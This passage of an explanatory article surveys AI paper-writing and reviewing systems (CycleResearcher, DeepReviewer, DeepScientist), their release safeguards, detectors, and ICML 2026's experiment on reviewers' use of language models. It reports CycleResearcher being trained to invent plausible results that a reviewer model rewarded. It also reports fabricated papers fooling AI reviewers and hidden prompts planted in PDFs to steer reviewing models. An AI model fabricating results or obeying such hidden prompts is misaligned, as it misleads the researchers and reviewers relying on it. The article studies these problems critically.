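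Without any attack, DeepReviewer accepted 30% of the papers it should have rejected. The strongest attacker raised this to 56%, and SafeReview brought it down to 45%, reversing less than half of that increase. Training the defender only once gave 47%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the repeated rounds. The repeated rounds helped more with good papers, cutting the share wrongly rejected from 28% to 22%. SafeReview's ranking of the attacked papers also correlated better with the human ranking (0.40 compared with 0.34), and the extra training did not make it worse on clean papers.

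### DeepScientist

Even a better reviewer can't tell whether the experiments in a paper took place. DeepScientist, which the group released in September 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, runs the experiments itself. It treats research as a search for the method with the best measured result (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Each test takes a lot of computation, so the system uses Bayesian optimization, in which quicker estimates guide the choice of which ideas to test.

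The system keeps a "Findings Memory" of published papers and code, its own earlier ideas, and the results of its tests, including the failures. In each cycle it retrieves up to 15 relevant records, looks for weaknesses in existing methods and proposes new ideas. A language model acting as reviewer then gives each idea three scores from 0 to 100, and the system tests the idea with the highest priority:

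$$\text{priority}=w_u v_u+w_q v_q+\kappa v_e$$

Here $v_u$ is the idea's estimated usefulness, $v_q$ its quality, and $v_e$ how much the system could learn by exploring it. The weights $w_u$, $w_q$ and $\kappa$ were all 1, so the priority was the sum of the three scores. An idea scoring 50, 55 and 80 would beat one scoring 70, 65 and 30 because it is more uncertain and so offers more to learn.

A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4 implements the chosen idea in a copy of the existing method's code and runs the experiment. DeepScientist then reruns the main program itself, because about half of the coding agent's first attempts did not finish properly. It stores the result in its memory. If the new method beats the old one, the system runs further experiments and writes a paper.

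Weng and colleagues gave it three tasks:

| Task | Method to beat | Previous result | DeepScientist's result | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which AI agent in a team caused a failure, and when | All at Once | 16.67% accuracy | 47.46% accuracy | 183.7% |
| Make a language model generate text faster | Token Recycling | 190.25 tokens per second | 193.90 tokens per second | 1.9% |
| Detect machine-written text | Binoculars | 0.800 AUROC | 0.863 AUROC | 7.9% |

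AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Each gain is a percentage of the earlier result, so the largest partly reflects a low starting point. The accuracies in the first row actually give a gain of 184.7%. For text detection, DeepScientist started from Fast-DetectGPT, which members of the same group had helped develop, but the reported gain is over another detector, Binoculars. DeepScientist's new detector also took about half as long as Binoculars, 60 milliseconds instead of 117.

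Over the three tasks, DeepScientist produced about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, using more than 20,000 GPU hours. Only 21 led to progress, or 1.9% of the tested ideas and 0.4% of all ideas. Experts examined 300 of the failures and found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors. Most of the others ran but brought no improvement or made the results worse.

Choosing ideas selectively seems to have helped. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, the success rate was "effectively zero". At a success rate of 1.9%, 300 tests would produce about six successes on average, and the chance of none would be about 0.3%.

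The whole effort cost about $100,000. At the reported average prices of $5 per idea, $20 per test and $150 for each success written up, the language models account for about half of that. The rest presumably went to computing time.

The paper calls this process fully autonomous, but people chose the tasks and starting methods, reproduced those methods by hand and prepared the test scripts. Three experts supervised the runs to catch invented output, and people inspected all the experimental results.

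### What real experiments leave for the judge

CycleReviewer could reward a paper for a convincing table of invented results. In DeepScientist, a language model still judges ideas before the experiment, but whether an idea counts as a success depends on the measured result. If the model overrates a bad idea, this usually wastes an experiment rather than putting a false claim in a paper.

A program can measure whether one method beats another on a benchmark, but someone still has to judge whether the comparison was fair, whether the gain would hold elsewhere and whether the explanation is right. Picking the best of hundreds of noisy tests can also exaggerate a gain, just as picking the best of 100 papers can inflate a simulated score. This matters more for the 1.9% gain in speed than for the near tripling of accuracy on the first task.

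Three experienced human reviewers assessed the five papers DeepScientist wrote. They praised the ideas as new, but criticized the papers for having too few benchmarks, missing important comparisons and offering too little analysis to support their claims. Their average rating was 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for ICLR 2025 submissions. No paper reached an average of 6, the score for a borderline acceptance.

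DeepReviewer scored the same papers higher, with an average of 5.90. It accepted three of the five, but none of the 28 papers it scored from other automated systems. Its average for six papers by CycleResearcher was 3.75, similar to the 3.92 reported in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. It gave DeepScientist's papers 2.90 out of 4 for soundness, compared with 2.27 from the experts. Five papers are too few for a firm conclusion, but DeepReviewer seems to have missed some of the experimental weaknesses the experts saw.

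### DeepReviewer 2.0

In March 2026 the group released a reviewing system, described in *DeepReviewer 2.0* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), that makes its criticisms easier for people to check. The system first reads a paper and records its claims, the evidence offered for each, the risks, and a list of points to verify. It then searches for material on those points and writes criticisms, each tied to a particular passage and paired with a suggested action. The system releases the review only if it covers enough of the paper and enough of its criticisms can be traced to their sources.

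DeepReviewer 2.0 needs no training on reviews. Running on a general model with 196 billion parameters, it found 37% of the major issues in 134 ICLR 2025 submissions under a strict count, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also won 72% of blind comparisons with a committee of human reviewers. Weng and colleagues present it as a tool to help reviewers, not to make decisions, and say it still has gaps, such as in checks on ethically sensitive matters.

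Guo and colleagues got weaker results when they ran the system on GPT-5.2. It covered 26% of the points human reviewers had considered, compared with 44% for the original DeepReviewer, and made the right decision on 41.5% of papers, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.2 alone. They used a different base model and counted all the human reviewers' points, not just the major ones, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. The low accuracy matters less for a system that isn't meant to make the decision, but poor coverage is a problem even for an assistant.

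*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) groups DeepReviewer 2.0 with ProReviewer as part of a move from imitating reviewers to producing reviews whose evidence people can inspect. A traceable criticism can still be wrong, though. Two people audited ProReviewer's reviews and found that its log supported 98% of the criticisms and other points they checked, but that only 87% of the log entries behind those points matched the paper under review. Misread tables were a main cause of the mismatches.

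## Safeguards, detection and the debate over automated papers and reviews, 2024 to 2026

CycleResearcher can write a convincing paper about experiments nobody ran, and anyone who downloads it can run it without the group's knowledge. Weng and colleagues therefore released it with several safeguards. In a warning above the abstract of *CycleResearcher*, they say they do not advocate using language models to write papers. They also thank their reviewers for helping them complete a fuller checklist of ethical considerations.

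### The terms of release

The paper lists these measures:

- Every paper written with the model must include a set statement, which begins "This paper was written with the assistance of CycleResearcher".
- All outputs carry watermarks.
- Users declare their institution and intended use before they get the models.
- A publisher with a legitimate concern can ask whether a particular author obtained the models in a given period. The group confirms only the access and does not reveal how the author used them.
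- Nobody may use the models in real peer review.
- A detector, Fast-DetectGPT, identifies text the models wrote.
- A method called SafetyLock protects the models' safety training.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into a specialist, can weaken the model's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests. SafetyLock, which several members of the group helped develop, restores the refusals by steering the model's internal activity toward patterns that accompanied safe answers in the original model. Weng and colleagues tested for misuse such as help with cyberattacks. Academic fraud is a different problem, because CycleResearcher's training included inventing plausible results.

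The set statement names the experimental results among the sections CycleResearcher helped to write, but does not say that the results may be invented. The license is stricter and requires users to label simulated experiments.

Some of these measures are easier to find on the release pages than others:

| Safeguard | On the release pages |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI assistance | A license condition, still on the 72B model's page in May 2026 |
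| Declaring institution and purpose | A download form for the original 12B model, as of March 2025 |
| Detector | Part of the project's software, as of April 2026 |
| Extra safety training | A separate version of the 12B model, with no mention of SafetyLock by name |
| Watermarks | No mention |
| Service for publishers | No mention |

For the original 12B model, Weng and colleagues asked for a detailed research plan and approved each download by hand. People who wanted the version with extra safety training only had to fill in a form, and approval was automatic, so no one checked whether their stated purpose was true.

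The service for publishers would need records of who downloaded the models. But under the 12B model's license, the group promises not to share users' information with third parties, and users can ask for it to be deleted. The records would also leave out anyone who got a copy from a colleague.

Weng and colleagues don't explain how the watermarks work or report a test of them. Their sample code runs the 12B model with general-purpose software and has no watermarking step. Unless the model's parameters produce the watermark, this code will produce text without one.

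### Rules for the reviewing models and DeepScientist

The rules for CycleReviewer are inconsistent. In one appendix, Weng and colleagues prohibit its use in real peer review, but in their ethics statement they allow it with full disclosure, and in another appendix they recommend it to major conferences. Under that proposal, area chairs would see its scores before making their recommendations. If a recommendation differed greatly from the scores, a senior area chair could ask for another opinion "without specifying the source of the concern". They also suggest using it to check candidates for best-paper awards and to decide which papers most urgently need an extra reviewer.

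The recommendation may describe future use, while the ban describes present use. But an area chair who doesn't know that a model's score prompted the second look can't judge how much weight to give it. There could be many such cases, since CycleReviewer disagreed with the conference's decision on about 26% of its test papers. At that rate, it would disagree on about 2,600 of 10,000 submissions, though Weng and colleagues don't define how large a difference should prompt a second look.

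The terms for DeepReviewer are clearer. The *DeepReviewer License* prohibits commercial use of the model, and prohibits its use for official reviewing without written permission. Users must label its reviews as AI-generated and declare its help in their papers. *DeepReview* states that the license requires users to disclose their institution and intended use, but the license has no such clause.

Weng and colleagues licensed DeepScientist, their most capable research system, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that allows commercial use and doesn't require anyone to disclose AI assistance. This license has fewer conditions than those of the group's other research systems, but DeepScientist directs other companies' models, so those companies' terms still apply.

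### How Fast-DetectGPT works

Fast-DetectGPT measures how predictable a text is to a language model, compared with other words the model might have chosen. Weng and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, to do the measuring. For each token, Llama calculates how likely that token was, given everything before it. The detector compares this with the likelihood of alternatives drawn from Llama's own predictions at the same point, and combines the differences into one number:

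$$d=\frac{\sum_j \log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})-\sum_j \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, $x_{<j}$ is the text before it, and $p$ is the probability Llama assigns. The alternatives at that position have an average log-probability of $\mu_j$ and a variance of $\sigma_j^2$. The score $d$ is the number of standard deviations by which the text's log-probability exceeds the average for the sampled alternatives. If $d$ is above a chosen threshold, the detector classifies the text as machine-written.

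Suppose the alternatives to a 400-token passage have an average total log-probability of −920, with a standard deviation of 30. A passage with a log-probability of −830 scores (−830 + 920) / 30 = 3, and one with −926 scores −0.2, so a threshold of 2 would flag only the first. These numbers are made up, and Weng and colleagues don't give their threshold. The method works because language models tend to pick words to which other models also assign high probability, while people's word choices are less predictable.

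Weng and colleagues tested the detector on their own models' outputs and on human text from their two test sets. It classified 95.14% of reviews correctly. Its accuracy on papers was 98.38% with the 12B version of CycleResearcher, 97.52% with the 72B version and 98.88% with the 123B version. A check takes about two seconds.

They report no tests on machine-written text that a person had edited or another model had paraphrased, or on human text that a model had polished, though a conference would often face such cases. Their sample code also uses low randomness settings, which make a model choose its most predictable words and so probably make its text easier to detect, but a user could raise these settings.

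### False accusations at conference scale

A detector that is 95% accurate can still accuse many innocent authors if most submissions are human-written. If 500 of 10,000 submissions are machine-written and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds, it will catch 475 of the machine-written papers. It will also flag 475 of the 9,500 human-written ones, so half of the accused authors would be innocent.

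With an error rate of 1.6%, close to the result for the 12B model's papers, the detector would flag 492 machine-written papers and 152 human-written ones, so nearly a quarter of its flags would still be wrong.

The split between the two kinds of error could be better than this. If Weng and colleagues tested equal numbers of human and machine-written reviews and calculated the F1 score for the machine-written ones, their figures imply that the detector missed about 10% of the machine-written reviews and flagged almost none of the human ones. But they don't report the two error rates separately, and a conference would need to know how often the detector flags human reviews before accusing anyone.

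Later evidence suggests that ordinary use of AI makes false accusations more likely. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classified human-written reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished the wording. Even a low rate of such errors would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. Many conferences allow reviewers to polish their text with a model, and they can't enforce their rules with a detector that doesn't distinguish polishing from full generation.

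### The case for and against automation

Weng and colleagues want their models to assist researchers. CycleResearcher would propose hypotheses and experimental designs for people to refine and test. They argue that this could particularly help researchers with few resources, but the hardware requirements weaken that argument. The 12B model needs at least one H100 processor, and the 123B model needs at least eight. DeepReviewer 2.0 is more accessible. The group opened it as a free online service for all scholars in March 2026, according to *AI-powered Research and Review Agents*, the project's GitHub page.

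The argument for automated help with reviewing is stronger, because human reviewers are under strain and miss a lot. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw the researchers had inserted. In another, with over 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, a model gave reviewers feedback on their drafts and left them to decide what to change. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, which became longer and, in a blind comparison, more informative.

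Critics fear that automation will flood conferences with papers. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* partly supports this concern, arguing that AI can produce papers and reviews quickly while checking the evidence in them still takes a lot of work. It also cautions that easier writing doesn't by itself prove that AI caused the rise in submissions. Weng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a flood and respond with disclosure and detection, both of which have the weaknesses described above.

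Another objection, which better models would not answer, concerns responsibility. Among the ICML 2026 reviewers who had not used a model and gave their reasons, 22% mentioned independent judgment, ownership or responsibility. About 12% of these reviewers opposed AI in peer review however capable it became, as did 22% of the area chairs who had not used it. One reviewer wanted the people judging a paper to have "at least read the paper by themselves". *DeepReview* shares some of the critics' concerns, warning that reviewers could lose skills by relying on a model and that it could disadvantage unconventional research.

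Critics also worry about AI judging AI. One respondent to the ICML survey feared that models would write papers to pass reviews by other models. CycleResearcher's training was a small version of this, with one model inventing results and another rewarding them. In the BadScientist experiments of 2025, AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers that an AI system had written to fool them. A longer-term fear is that such papers will become training material for later models and mislead them, but there is much less evidence about this.

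The evidence so far favors tools that comment on a person's work over tools that replace the person. Several conferences have taken roughly this approach. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR asked authors to state, both in the paper and on the submission form, how they had used language models. Authors remain responsible for everything they submit, so a substantial falsehood from a model, such as CycleResearcher's invented results presented as real, counts as their own ethics violation.

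AAAI, a general AI conference, ran a pilot with AI-written reviews for its 2026 meeting. Kim and colleagues asked ICML's reviewers and area chairs about a similar trial, with clearly labeled AI reviews alongside human ones, and found that 54% supported some form of it and 30% opposed it. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* for 2026 compares open-ended use of a model with more structured guidance. Reviewers and authors must consent, and the organizers log everything reviewers ask the model.

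### The ICML 2026 experiment

In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. One banned it entirely. The other let reviewers use models to understand a paper and its related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the ban, and reviewers who strongly preferred to use a model were never placed under it.

To compare the policies, Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either one and moved a random 10% to the ban. The outcomes were nearly identical:

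| Outcome | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated the reviews 0.08 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, where the conference allowed limited use. Longer reviews may account for about half of that difference.

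The researchers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one of the two policies and compared their reviews of the same papers. Across 940 papers, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, and the area chairs' ratings showed no clear difference.

These results are about the policy, which many reviewers didn't follow. In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model. Under the other policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The survey excluded reviewers the organizers had already caught.

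Other measures gave very different rates. ICML had put hidden instructions in the submitted PDFs for any model that read them to include two particular phrases in its review. Authors have used hidden prompts in the same way to raise their scores. Pangram, a commercial detector, also classified a sample of reviews from the randomly assigned reviewers.

| Measure | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
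| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The hidden phrases caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer. Pangram may have flagged some human-written reviews, and some survey respondents may not have admitted using a model. The true rate under the ban is uncertain, but it was clearly well above 1.5%.

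This uncertainty affects what the experiment can show about AI use itself. The 95% confidence interval for the score difference between reviews of the same paper was −0.067 to 0.071. If the policy changed the behavior of 69% of reviewers, the gap in the survey, the data would allow an effect of up to about 0.10 points among those reviewers. If it changed the behavior of only 13%, the gap in Pangram's results, the data would allow up to about 0.55 points. This rough calculation assumes the policy influenced scores only through the use of models. The experiment also compared banning AI with allowing limited help, so it can't show whether fully automated reviews would lead to the same decisions.

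ICML's enforcement avoided the false accusations that generic detectors risk. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organizers drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every case. They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work.

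The method is easy to evade once people know about it, and news of it spread early in the review period. Most of the models the organizers tried followed the instructions over 80% of the time, but a model trained to ignore hidden prompts, such as SafeReview, might not.

CycleResearcher's safeguards depend on users keeping promises that are much more weakly enforced than ICML's ban. ICML's reviewers had agreed to the ban, saw a reminder on every paper and risked having their own papers rejected, yet more than a fifth of those surveyed still broke it. Someone who downloads CycleResearcher ticks a few boxes, and the group can't see how they use it.

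Promises had some effect at ICML, where random assignment to the ban raised the share of reviews that Pangram classified as human-written from 35.4% to 48.2%. Reviewers who admitted doubtful use often blamed their workload or unclear rules, so fewer papers per reviewer and clearer examples might improve compliance. Many respondents suggested holding reviewers accountable for the quality of their reviews, whatever tools they used. ICLR's rule on falsehoods similarly holds authors accountable whether or not anyone can prove that a model wrote the text, but someone still has to find the false claim.
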